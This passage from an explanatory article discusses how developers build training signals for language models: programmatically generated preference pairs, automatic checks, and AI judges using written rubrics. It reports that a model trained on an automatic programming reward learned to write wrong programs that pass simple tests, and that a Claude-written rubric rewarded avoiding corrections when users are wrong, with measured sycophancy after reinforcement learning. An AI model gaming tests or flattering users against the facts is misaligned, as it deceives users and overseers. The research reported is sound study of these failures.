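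Programs can produce some pairs without annotators. For mathematics, a developer can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. For instructions such as "respond in all lowercase", the developer can generate one response with the instruction and one without it, then check the result with code. Lambert says such pairs can work better in these narrow domains than pairs labelled by judging response quality. But the check has to cover what the developer wants. Wen and colleagues' programming reward was fully automatic, and the model trained on it still learned to write wrong programs that passed simple tests.

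Where no program can check the answer, developers can have a language model grade responses against a written rubric. Shapira and colleagues see their findings as support for such alternatives, which might avoid annotators' biases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a rubric can also introduce sycophancy. They asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, chosen because an AI judge was likely to interpret them sycophantically. The request did not mention sycophancy, but in one rubric Claude instructed the judge to reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

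They then trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning on each rubric, and on a matching rubric that favoured the opposite of the value. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases and the second in 36.9%. A model trained with a neutral judge did so in 37.9%. The gap between the two groups was 0.3 points after ten steps and was still growing at the end. With 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in both directions, so the experiment shows that rubrics can cause the problem but not how often they do.

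An AI judge may apply a flawed rubric more consistently than any group of annotators would, and so repeat the rubric's error on every response. The developer can at least read the rubric and delete the line that causes the error, whereas annotators may not know that they favour agreement.
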